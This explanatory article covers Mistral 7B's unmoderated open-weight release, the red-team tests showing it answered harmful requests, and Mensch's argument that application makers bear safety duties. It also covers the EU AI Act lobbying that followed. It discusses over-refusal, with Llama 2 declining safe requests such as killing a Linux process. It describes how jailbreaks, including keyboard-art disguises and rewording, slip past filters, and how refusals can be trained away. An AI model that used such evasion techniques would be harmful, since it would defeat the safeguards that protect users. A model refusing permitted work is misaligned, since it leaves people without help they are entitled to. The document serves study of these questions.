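# Mistral AI's argument that application makers, not model makers, are responsible for AI guardrails

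## Mistral 7B: what was released in September 2023 and what critics objected to

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in spring 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Within weeks it had raised €105 million at a valuation of €240 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023). Its valuation had passed €21 billion by September 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

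The company's first model, Mistral 7B, came out on 27 September 2023. Anyone could download it, and critics objected because it would answer many requests that other companies had trained their chatbots to refuse. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mensch, the chief executive, replied a week later that safety is the job of the developers who build applications on a model, not of the company that trains it. Mistral soon used the same reasoning to argue against regulating such models in the European Union's AI Act. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what a model maker can still control once anyone can download the model.

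### Open weights and the places a guardrail can sit

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training that determine these predictions. Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion of them. OpenAI keeps the weights of models such as GPT-4 on its own computers and sells access, so every request passes through its systems. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model, train it further or pass it on without the maker knowing.

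Mistral published two versions of the model, base and instruct. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. An instruct model is the same model trained further on examples of requests and suitable responses, so that it answers questions. Mistral trained its instruct version, Mistral 7B Instruct, on instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

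A guardrail is any measure that stops a model, or an application built on one, from producing unwanted content. Guardrails can go in several places, and publishing a model's weights changes who controls each place.

| Place | How the guardrail works | Who controls it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model maker leaves dangerous or abusive material out of what the model learns from | The model maker, up to release; afterwards anyone can train the missing material back in |
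| Weights | Further training teaches the model to refuse certain requests | The model maker sets it; anyone with a copy can train it away |
| System prompt | Standing instructions reach the model ahead of the user's message | Whoever runs the model |
| Input and output filters | A separate program checks the request, the response or both, and blocks what it flags | Whoever runs the model |
| Terms of use | The licence forbids certain uses | The model maker writes them, but can enforce them only by legal means |

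For a model that stays on its maker's computers, every entry in the right-hand column would be the maker. The maker of an open-weight model controls only the licence and the guardrails it builds in before release. These guardrails are also easy to undo. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, write that bad actors can "trivially subvert" current safeguards. A learned refusal in an open-weight model is therefore a default, which still affects the many people who run the model unmodified.

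System-level guardrails (system prompts and filters) have different advantages. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) point out in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* that a system prompt requires no extra training and that applications differ in what they need to block. For example, a children's tutor and a tool for content moderators could use the same model with quite different rules.

### The release

Mistral announced the model in a tweet that contained only a download link. The technology news site 404 Media dated the tweet to Tuesday 26 September, while Mistral dates the release to the 27th. Twitter bases the number in a tweet's address on the time of posting, and the address given on a Hugging Face page corresponds to 03:44 UTC on Wednesday 27 September. That was early morning in Paris and late Tuesday evening in New York. Someone who uploaded a copy of the file to Hugging Face that day wrote that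 Mistral had released it "with no further information" (Hugging Face, *mistral-7B-v0.1*).

The link was a magnet link, for use with BitTorrent. People who have downloaded a file through BitTorrent share pieces of it with the next people who want it, and the magnet link identifies the file by a fingerprint computed from its contents. As long as one person keeps sharing the file, anyone with the link can get a complete copy, so Mistral could not withdraw it by taking down a web page. Nor could Mistral correct the file, because an altered version would have a different fingerprint and count as a different torrent. In this sense the model was "undeletable", as 404 Media's headline put it. Much the same is true of weights posted on an ordinary website once people have copied them. Mistral continued to release models this way, and in April 2024 Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for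 mixtral-8x22b*, called the raw torrent link the company's "standard operating procedure".

Mistral released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, and told users that the model "can be used without restrictions". The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) adds one condition, that users must give attribution. Meta's Llama models, the best-known open-weight models of the time, were also free to download but came with significant limits on use (Clark, 2023, *Import AI 342*). Mistral's licence had no such limits, so a person who used Mistral 7B to write fraudulent emails might break the law but would not breach the licence.

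Mistral AI gave its explanation in two blog posts. The technical one, *Mistral 7B* (2023), compared the model with Meta's Llama 2, released that July. Mistral 7B beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company ran, and the instruct version beat the chat version of the same Llama model. The benchmarks covered commonsense reasoning, world knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics, code and some popular mixed tests, but none measured how the model handled harmful requests.

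Mistral AI gave its reasons in the other post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), where it argued that community development of open models is the surest way to "fight censorship and bias". It objected that a company selling access to a closed model decides what the model will and will not write, and that its customers must accept those decisions. With access to the weights, it said, application makers can "customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". Mistral also presented openness as a protection against misuse, because public institutions and companies could inspect open models for flaws. The post contains part of the argument that Mensch made a week later. It presents control over guardrails as a benefit to application makers but does not yet describe guardrails as their duty.

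### The test by Röttger and 404 Media

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, asked the model a series of harmful questions and posted a list of 178 questions and answers. The list became the main evidence in 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. That article was out by 29 September, when Slashdot's *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* (2023) covered it. 404 Media's reporters also ran their own tests. Between them, Röttger and the reporters got the model to answer questions on ethnic cleansing, racial segregation, suicide, killing a spouse, and making and buying illegal drugs.

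The model refused some harmful questions. It declined a question about beating a spouse and suggested a therapist, yet it answered questions about killing a spouse and about attacking a woman in the street. It argued against the premise when asked why Jewish people should be kept out of higher education, but it gave some benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars when asked about them. This pattern does not look like a deliberate safety policy. The refusals may have come from the public instruction data, some of which could have contained refusals by other chatbots, but this is a guess because Mistral published no details of its training data.

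The article names the downloaded base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Röttger's answers more likely came from the instruct version, which he and his colleagues name in their later paper. Refusing is also something an instruct model learns to do.

A list like this is good evidence that the model, as shipped, would answer plain requests for harmful material without any trick to get around its defences. It does not show how often the model would refuse in ordinary use, because the tester chose the questions and few users ask such things. Nor does it show that the answers were accurate, or that they gave anyone an ability they lacked. 404 Media conceded the defenders' point that the information was already on the internet, but replied that presentation matters too, pointing out that a Google search on killing one's wife returned a domestic violence hotline as its first result. The list also covers only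 the bare model, whereas a finished product might have had a system prompt and filters around it.

The original criticism did not compare Mistral 7B with other models, but two later studies did. Röttger, the original critic, co-wrote both, so they are not independent, but their methods are public and their prompts fixed. For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They classified the answers by hand. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering, for example by declining and then answering anyway.

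| Model | Unsafe questions: full refusal + partial refusal | Safe questions: full refusal + partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 23.5% + 12.5% | 0.8% + 0.8% |
| Llama 2 chat (70B), no system prompt | 97.5% + 2.5% | 14% + 15.6% |
| Llama 2 chat (70B), original system prompt | 99.5% + 0.5% | 38% + 21.6% |
| GPT-4, standard system prompt | 97.5% + 2% | 6.4% + 2% |

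Mistral's model fully complied with the remaining 64% of the unsafe questions. It also refused far fewer safe questions than Llama 2, which declined to say where to buy a can of coke. Within days of the release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, had remarked that users found the Mistral models more helpful than Llama 2, and that safety measures come to look like a tax when they make a model less useful. The figures support his point about Llama 2, but GPT-4 refused nearly all the unsafe questions while refusing far fewer safe ones than Llama 2 did.

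Vidgen and colleagues used 100 blunter prompts, covering suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. With no system prompt, 49% of the Mistral model's responses were unsafe, against none from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model Mistral had chosen for its comparison. (One sentence in the paper gives Mistral's figure as 46%.) Mistral's rate ranged from 35% on child abuse to 65% on fraud. Its overall rate was lower than the 64% in the other study partly because Vidgen and colleagues did not count a compliant answer as unsafe if it was too poor to help anyone, whereas Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer. Three of the eleven open models tested did worse than Mistral's, one of them at 69%.

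Both papers warn that failing a short test reveals a real weakness, but passing it proves little, because the next prompt might draw a harmful answer. Röttger and colleagues also found that tiny changes in wording could make a model comply with a request it had refused. The warning about passing matters less for Mistral 7B, because it failed. The percentages are imprecise, but the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 2 is too wide to be explained by the wording of the prompts.

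### Two complaints, and a sentence added later

Much of the reaction concerned the missing guardrails. 404 Media found it hard not to read the release as "an ideological statement", and supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, praised it for the same reason. Clark wrote that Mistral had apparently made no attempt to shape the models for safety. Critics who make this complaint think model makers should build in some refusals, a view Mistral could dispute.

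Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had not been open about safety, which he told 404 Media "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He argued that Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that if it had meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. He thought a well-funded company with a model likely to be widely used had a responsibility to be open about this, especially since it was offering the model as an alternative to Llama 2, whose developers had made safety a design principle. "Or even mentioned" is slightly too strong, since Mistral had written about misuse in general terms. But he was right that the company had published no safety results for this model, only a page of performance comparisons.

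This second complaint is harder for Mistral to answer, because it does not depend on who should build the guardrails. Even if that duty falls entirely on application makers, they need to know that the model they downloaded has none, and in the first hours after release they had to find that out for themselves.

Mistral later added a warning to its technical blog post, which now says that Mistral 7B Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism" and invites the community to help make the model respect guardrails. 404 Media compared archived copies of the page on the Wayback Machine and reported that Mistral had added the passage after Röttger tweeted his results. A similar line on the model's Hugging Face page was also missing at first. Mistral must have made the addition quickly, since 404 Media quoted the new wording in its report and Clark quoted it on 2 October. The post still has its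 original date, 27 September 2023, and doesn't mention the change, so a reader today would naturally assume the warning had been there from the start.

Röttger and colleagues write that they sent the Mistral team examples of the instruct model's unsafe answers and that a release note appeared "shortly after". Given this timing, the criticism very likely prompted the note, although Mistral did not immediately respond when 404 Media asked for comment. They also describe the note as stating that the model was intentionally unmoderated, but Mistral called the instruct model "a quick demonstration" and said that it lacked moderation, not that the omission was deliberate. The note supplied the disclosure Röttger had asked for, but no evaluation. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), published in October, included the company's first published safety test and proposed a system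 prompt that application makers could add.

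## The argument that safety belongs to the application maker

Mistral's release note left open whether the company had meant to ship a model without moderation. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said at the Sifted Summit, in remarks Sifted reported on 4 October 2023. He argued that the safest approach is to build a model with no limits on its answers, then add instructions about what it should refuse. He described Mistral's models as middleware (software that sits underneath other software) and as "almost" a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary programs. He said that responsibility for distributing AI systems safely "lies with the application maker".

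Mensch also accepted that companies like his own have a duty to provide developers with tools to guardrail models. In effect, he claimed that a model maker may release a model that answers everything, provided that others have the means to restrain it. He put the general point more strongly in a podcast interview that December, which Midha, Mensch and Ermon (2024) republished in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)*. He argued there that technology is neutral and that people were confusing the model with the application.

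Mensch did not set the argument out in steps, but his remarks and Mistral's blog posts suggest the following:

1. A model is a general tool.
2. What counts as harmful depends on the application.
3. The application maker controls the context in which people use the model.
4. Guardrails that the application maker adds to a finished model work.
5. Responsibility for safety therefore lies with the application maker.

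### A model as a general tool

Mistral 7B is general, as a programming language is. The same weights can summarise a contract, write code or run a companion chatbot, and Mistral could not foresee every use. But the comparison is weak because the model, unlike a language, can supply harmful information. Someone who writes malware in Python has to know how malware works or find out elsewhere. Mistral 7B could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, according to Sifted, and the information behind them came from training data that Mistral had chosen. The comparison suits the base model a little better than the instruct model, which Mistral had trained to answer questions and which works as a chatbot as soon as someone runs it.

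A defender of Mensch could compare the model to a library or a search engine instead. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue along these lines in *AI safety is not a model property*, pointing out that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of a biological attack are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading them. They want people to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technology. A small model from 2023 probably added little. But this defence depends on the model being weak, so it doesn't apply to a stronger one.

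Engineers who build general components often reason as Mensch did. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that those working furthest from the end user were especially likely to call technology neutral. One compared his work to making pipe-making equipment, which a customer then used to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. That excuse is fair when the maker could not have foreseen the use, but Mistral could have foreseen that people would ask its model how to make a bomb, since the chatbots of Meta, OpenAI and Google already refused to explain it.

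### Harm that depends on the application

The claim that harm depends on the application has better support. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email may simply mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

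Context can also make openly harmful text legitimate. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) needed harmful requests and responses for *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of moderation filters, and generated many of them with an uncensored version of a Mistral model. A model that always refused would have been useless to them. A model's built-in caution can also interfere with an application's own rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models asked to moderate content by one narrow criterion sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead and blocked text that the criterion allowed.

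But some content is harmful in nearly any application. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material and think it important to train models to refuse requests for it. Vidgen and colleagues chose their test prompts because almost every application should refuse them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), who work on safety engineering at the University of York, make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers judge "downstream" safety in a context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speed limits and in particular weather. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model can do whatever the application. The paper's examples include explaining how to make bombs, which was one of the answers for which critics attacked Mistral.

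Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images of people who had not consented as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether someone has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile, whereas a refusal to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a model maker can reasonably build in a refusal even where harm depends on context, if it blocks few legitimate uses. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 reply to their essay, similarly argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful.

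### Control over the context and knowledge of the model

An application maker writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and usually knows something about the users. None of this helps when someone downloads the weights to do harm, because no separate application maker is involved and that person has no reason to add guardrails against their own plans.

Mensch's side can reasonably reply that built-in refusals would not stop this person either, since a determined user can train them away. So the objection gives little support to critics who wanted Mistral to build in refusals. It matters more for what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights, two decisions that only the model maker can make. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

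A default refusal can still help other users, such as a person in distress who asks about suicide.

Mensch's division between model makers and application makers also leaves out the companies that host models. Vidgen and colleagues reached the open models in their study through Replicate, which runs models for other people. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A host can look at hundreds of requests from one account, which makes misuse easier to recognise than from a single request.

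Application makers control the context, but only Mistral knew exactly what the model had learned from. Jatinder Singh, who studies AI supply chains at Cambridge, explains in ai@cam's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* that each organisation in a chain sees only part of it and so struggles to judge whether the components it uses are appropriate. Application makers can test a model themselves, but then thousands of them must repeat the work, some without the expertise to do it well. Mistral could have tested the model once and published the results.

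Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and often argue that the duty to prevent it should fall on that party. Under this principle, testing the bare model clearly falls to the model maker, while testing a finished product falls to the application maker, since nobody else knows the system prompt, the filters and the users.

### Whether guardrails added later work

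*Mistral 7B*, a paper published shortly after Mensch's remarks, gives Mistral AI's own evidence on this point. It proposes a system prompt of four short sentences, including an instruction to "avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". With this system prompt, the instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in Mistral's test. The paper does not report the result without it, so the test does not show how much difference the system prompt made.

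Mistral also measured how much system prompts reduced usefulness on MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores a chatbot's answers out of ten. The instruct model scored 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Meta's for Llama 2. Mistral then asked both companies' models how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. With its own system prompt, Mistral's model explained the command, while Llama 2 with Meta's system prompt refused on the grounds that harming processes was unethical. Both models answered correctly without system prompts, so in this case an application maker could have prevented the needless refusal by changing a few lines of text.

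In another experiment, Mistral used the instruct model as a filter. It asked the model to classify a text as acceptable or as belonging to one of three categories: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on matters such as law or medicine. An application maker could then decide which categories to block. On a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, Mistral found that the filter let through 95.6% of the acceptable prompts (its recall) and that 99.4% of the prompts it let through were acceptable (its precision).

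Suppose the set contained 500 acceptable and 500 harmful prompts. A recall of 95.6% means that 478 acceptable prompts passed and 22 were blocked. If those 478 made up 99.4% of everything that passed, about 3 harmful prompts also passed. These are good results, but Mistral built the test set itself, and real users send far fewer harmful requests. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, a filter with the same error rates would still stop nearly all the harmful ones, but more than four in five of the requests it blocked would be acceptable.

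Vidgen and colleagues independently tested Mistral's system prompt on 15 models and found that it cut the average share of unsafe responses from 25% to 16%. For Mistral 7B the share fell from just under half to 10%, a large effect for a four-sentence prompt but well short of the perfect score in Mistral's own test. The two tests used different prompts, and Vidgen and colleagues marked the system prompt with a plain text label so that they could treat all the models alike, which may have weakened it. The effect also varied by model. Unsafe responses fell from 50% to 15% for Wizard-Mega, another open model, but rose from 69% to 73% for Dolly v2. An application maker can rely on a system prompt only if the model maker has trained the model to follow one.

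In the same study, Mistral's moderation prompt judged only 45% of model responses correctly, recognising 75% of the unsafe ones but 38% of the safe ones. This was a different task from Mistral's, since many of the safe responses were refusals of appalling requests, and the filter may have reacted to the requests. When Vidgen and colleagues showed it the 100 unsafe prompts alone, it flagged 89. GPT-4, given a simple instruction, judged 89% of the responses correctly, so a decent filter was available by early 2024 to application makers willing to pay OpenAI for it.

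Filters have improved since then. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Mariaccia and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial systems and judged none good enough for high-stakes use. A year later, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems, including specialised filters and general models instructed to act as filters. The table converts some of their results, and Mistral's from 2023, into errors per 500 acceptable and 500 harmful texts. The test sets differ, so the rows do not measure progress over time.

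| Filter | What it judged | Test set | Acceptable texts blocked | Harmful texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Prompts | Mistral's own | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Requests | Independent | 0 | 26 |
| Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model | Requests | Independent | 9 | 36 |
| Ministral 3B | Responses | Independent | 35 | 20 |

Qwen3Guard, the best filter for requests, took about a fifth of a second and cost about 13 US cents per thousand requests, which even a small application maker could afford. However, the test was fairly easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, attacks spread over several messages and real traffic. On its strict setting, Qwen3Guard also blocks texts it labels merely controversial. This did no harm in this test, because every acceptable request was plainly harmless, but it could be a nuisance in a medical application,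 for example. On the looser setting, the filter caught only 82% of harmful requests.

Filters do much worse against jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a guardrail. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95% of them but also flagged 82% of the harmless requests, many of which used the same kinds of disguise. GPT-5.2 caught about 90% and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. When the researchers drew the words of a request with keyboard characters, half of the systems caught fewer than 12% of the harmful requests. Jailbreaks can also get past learned refusals, so these results are a reason not to rely on any one guardrail.

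An application maker who uses someone else's filter also accepts that person or company's definition of harm. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three filters, including Meta's Llama Guard. Llama Guard's fourteen categories derive from Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property. The other two filters agreed with each other more than either did with Llama Guard. Mistral had promised application makers freedom from the choices of closed-model companies, but those who can't build their own filter may depend on similar choices by filter makers.

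Guardrails added later work fairly well on plain requests, then, but that doesn't justify leaving refusals out of the model, because the two can work together. The best filters in Waibl and colleagues' test missed roughly 4% of unsafe responses. If a model answers 49% of harmful requests unsafely, a filter with that miss rate would let unsafe answers through on about 2% of those requests. If the model answers only 10% unsafely, the figure falls to 0.4%. This assumes that the model and the filter fail independently, which is optimistic, since the same disguise may fool both. To justify leaving refusals out, Mensch must also claim that they make a model much less useful. Llama 2's needless refusals in the study by Röttger and colleagues support that claim, but GPT-4's results there do not.

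### From control to responsibility

Even if every step held, the argument would show only that application makers can and should prevent harm. Others could still have a duty to prevent it too, just as carmakers must fit working brakes even though drivers have a duty to brake.

The word "responsibility" also has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having contributed to a harm. If a chatbot built on Mistral 7B tells a user how to poison someone, the user, the application maker and Mistral have all contributed, so causal responsibility does not belong to the application maker alone.

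Moral responsibility depends more on what each party could foresee, what it could have done and what it gained. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of Mensch's reasoning. They think that safety depends mostly on context and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. But they conclude that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. Mistral was also able to take specific steps, including the testing and disclosure that Röttger had asked for.

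The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed generally acknowledged that AI could do harm, but saw dealing with it as someone else's job, almost always at another point in the supply chain. One, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, and placed "the final responsibility" with the client who would deploy the service. But engineers closer to the finished product also passed responsibility on. A sample of 27 is too small to show how common this is, and an engineer who points to someone else may be right. Still, the interviews show how a duty can go unmet when everyone assigns it to the next party. Mensch's argument carries the same risk unless someone checks that application makers do their part.

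Other researchers doubt that the chain divides so neatly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains are not modular enough for people to isolate a fault and easily correct it, which counts against treating a model as ordinary middleware. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh found that often no single party can legitimately be held accountable for an algorithm's output, according to a review of their work in the online law journal Jotwell. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, advises policymakers to work out how each supply chain operates and give each party the duties that suit it. For an open-weight model, that could mean testing and disclosure for the model maker, monitoring for the host, and system prompts, filters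 and product tests for the application maker.

Mistral's position had an obvious legal gap. Mensch assigned safety to application makers in a conference talk, but the Apache 2.0 licence puts no safety duty on them. It also disclaims any warranty from Mistral and limits the company's liability. A company could offer the bare model to the public without breaching the licence, and anyone harmed would have to rely on general law, such as the rules on negligence or defective products. Mistral could have added a condition to the licence, such as requiring a filter on products open to the public. The condition would have been hard to enforce, and the model would no longer have been usable "without restrictions", but it would have put application makers' duty in writing. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar gap on the model maker's side in 2024, when they wrote that the law had no tool to make developers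 bear their share of the costs.

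## "Regulate uses, not technology": the argument in the EU AI Act negotiations

When Mensch spoke in October 2023, the European Union was already negotiating the AI Act, a law that could settle which companies had which duties. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. The original proposal suited Mensch's argument because it based a company's duties on what people would use its AI system for.

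### A law built around uses

The 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and border control, and required some other systems to be transparent. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the negotiations. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the law as built on Europe's product safety regime. Under such a regime, a manufacturer is responsible for the safety of its finished product. A company selling software to screen job applicants would therefore have had to meet the high-risk rules, while the supplier of the model inside it would only have had to cooperate.

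This worked for the narrow models the Commission had in mind, such as one trained only to classify images, but not for foundation models, which their makers train for many purposes. Bruegel's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that regulators can assess the risks of a single-purpose model reasonably well, but struggle with one that people can adapt to almost any purpose. If the law put no duties on the maker of such a model, application makers would be responsible for a component whose training data they had never seen. If it treated the model as high-risk because someone might use it in recruitment, the maker would have to meet the high-risk requirements even for harmless uses.

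The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later, and it exempted model makers that forbade high-risk uses in their terms. The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its draft required makers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts. It also required makers of generative models to design them not to produce illegal content, which would have made some built-in guardrails a legal duty.

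### From compliance costs to a principle

At the end of that month, about 160 senior executives signed an open letter against the draft. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* names Mensch, Lample and Lacroix among them, whose company was only weeks old. The signatories warned that companies working with foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", as quoted in *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. They accepted a duty of care but wanted a body of experts to oversee it instead of detailed legal rules. Lawmakers could have addressed much of this complaint by reducing the cost of compliance.

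Mensch made a broader objection in his post of mid-November 2023, writing that "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He extended his programming-language comparison to the law, arguing that governments ban malware and strengthen networks but do not regulate the C language just because someone could write malware in it. He saw nothing in how foundation models behave that justified a different approach. In his podcast interview that December, he said there was "no point in regulating something that is neutral in itself" (quoted in Midha and colleagues).

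The engine was a poor choice of example, because the EU regulates some engines before anyone installs them. Regulation 2016/1628 sets emission limits for engines sold for use in diggers, lawnmowers and other off-road machinery. Lawmakers can sensibly regulate a component when one of its properties matters in nearly every use, as an engine's exhaust fumes do. Mensch's principle does not address whether foundation models have such properties, though a tendency to explain bomb-making may plausibly be one.

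Mensch also addressed the worry that model makers would do nothing about safety if the law left them alone, in a 2024 interview for *Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers for LLMs*, an episode of the venture capital firm Redpoint's podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to an automatic summary of the recording by TubeGraph, he argued that regulators should press application makers to prove that their products work safely. Application makers would then look for models that are easier to control and check, and model makers would have to supply them or lose business.

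This could well work for a bank that is choosing between two models and can test both. It works less well when customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and they often need information from the model maker to tell the difference. A fraudster who downloads the weights creates no demand for safety. The pressure also depends on strict rules for applications, and the Commission expected such rules to cover at most 15% of applications.

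### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

By autumn 2023 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed two tiers of rules, with basic transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for the most powerful. France opposed this, with growing support from Germany and Italy, and on 10 November the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it. The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

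*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a paper by France, Germany and Italy, relies on the same distinction as Mensch's post. It states that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in the applications. It proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Each model maker would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits. The card might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, bias studies and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

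There would be no sanctions at first. If model makers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches during an observation period, the EU could study the failures and introduce sanctions. The governments also rejected Spain's two tiers. According to The Decoder, they feared that if a code bound only the largest companies, which were mostly American, customers would trust smaller European ones less.

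The paper was milder than the Parliament's draft but stricter than Mensch's principle, since it put a duty on every model maker. Under it, Mistral would probably have had to publish safety results for Mistral 7B. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that a parliamentary official nevertheless called the paper "a declaration of war". Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, replied that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others in the supply chain. According to Meyer's *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), Voss added that the Parliament was asking for exactly this.

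### Mistral's part in the French position

Mistral had unusual access to policymakers for a company of about twenty people. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) documents that Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was created, and that President Macron invited the company to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Mensch sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta.

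So did Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the minutes of a parliamentary inquiry. He also helped initiate the open letter. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that after he left office, France's transparency authority barred him for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the tech sector. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the lobbying ban as a ban on lobbying his former government colleagues. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister at the time of the dispute, denied the allegations about O's influence and said that preventing conflicts of interest was the authority's task.

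Critics infer from this that Mistral shaped France's position. The senator Catherine Morin-Desailly stated it as fact in parliament, according to PYMNTS, and Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, writes that the three governments acted under pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German model maker. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies' influence was decisive. Its most striking evidence is a tweet by Stanislas Polu, though he founded a different company, Dust. Polu wrote after the Élysée dinner that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

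Mistral probably influenced the negotiations, but nobody has shown that its influence was decisive. Mensch's public post cannot have caused the deadlock, which began several days before Willison quoted it. The argument also didn't originate with Mistral. Microsoft had asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology", and OpenAI had made the same case before it launched ChatGPT. Aleph Alpha put the argument to the German government, whose ministers and senior officials it met twelve times between June and November 2023. France also had its own reason to listen, because it wanted a national rival to the American companies.

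O told the inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed "one iota" when he moved from government to Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts his work for the company with his remark as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation". That remark was too general to prove a reversal, because a person can want strict rules for uses and none for models. O also said that the provisions he objected to dated from September 2023, but the open letter had already criticized rules for foundation models in June.

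In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap justifies the question, but Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

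### Objections from outside the negotiations

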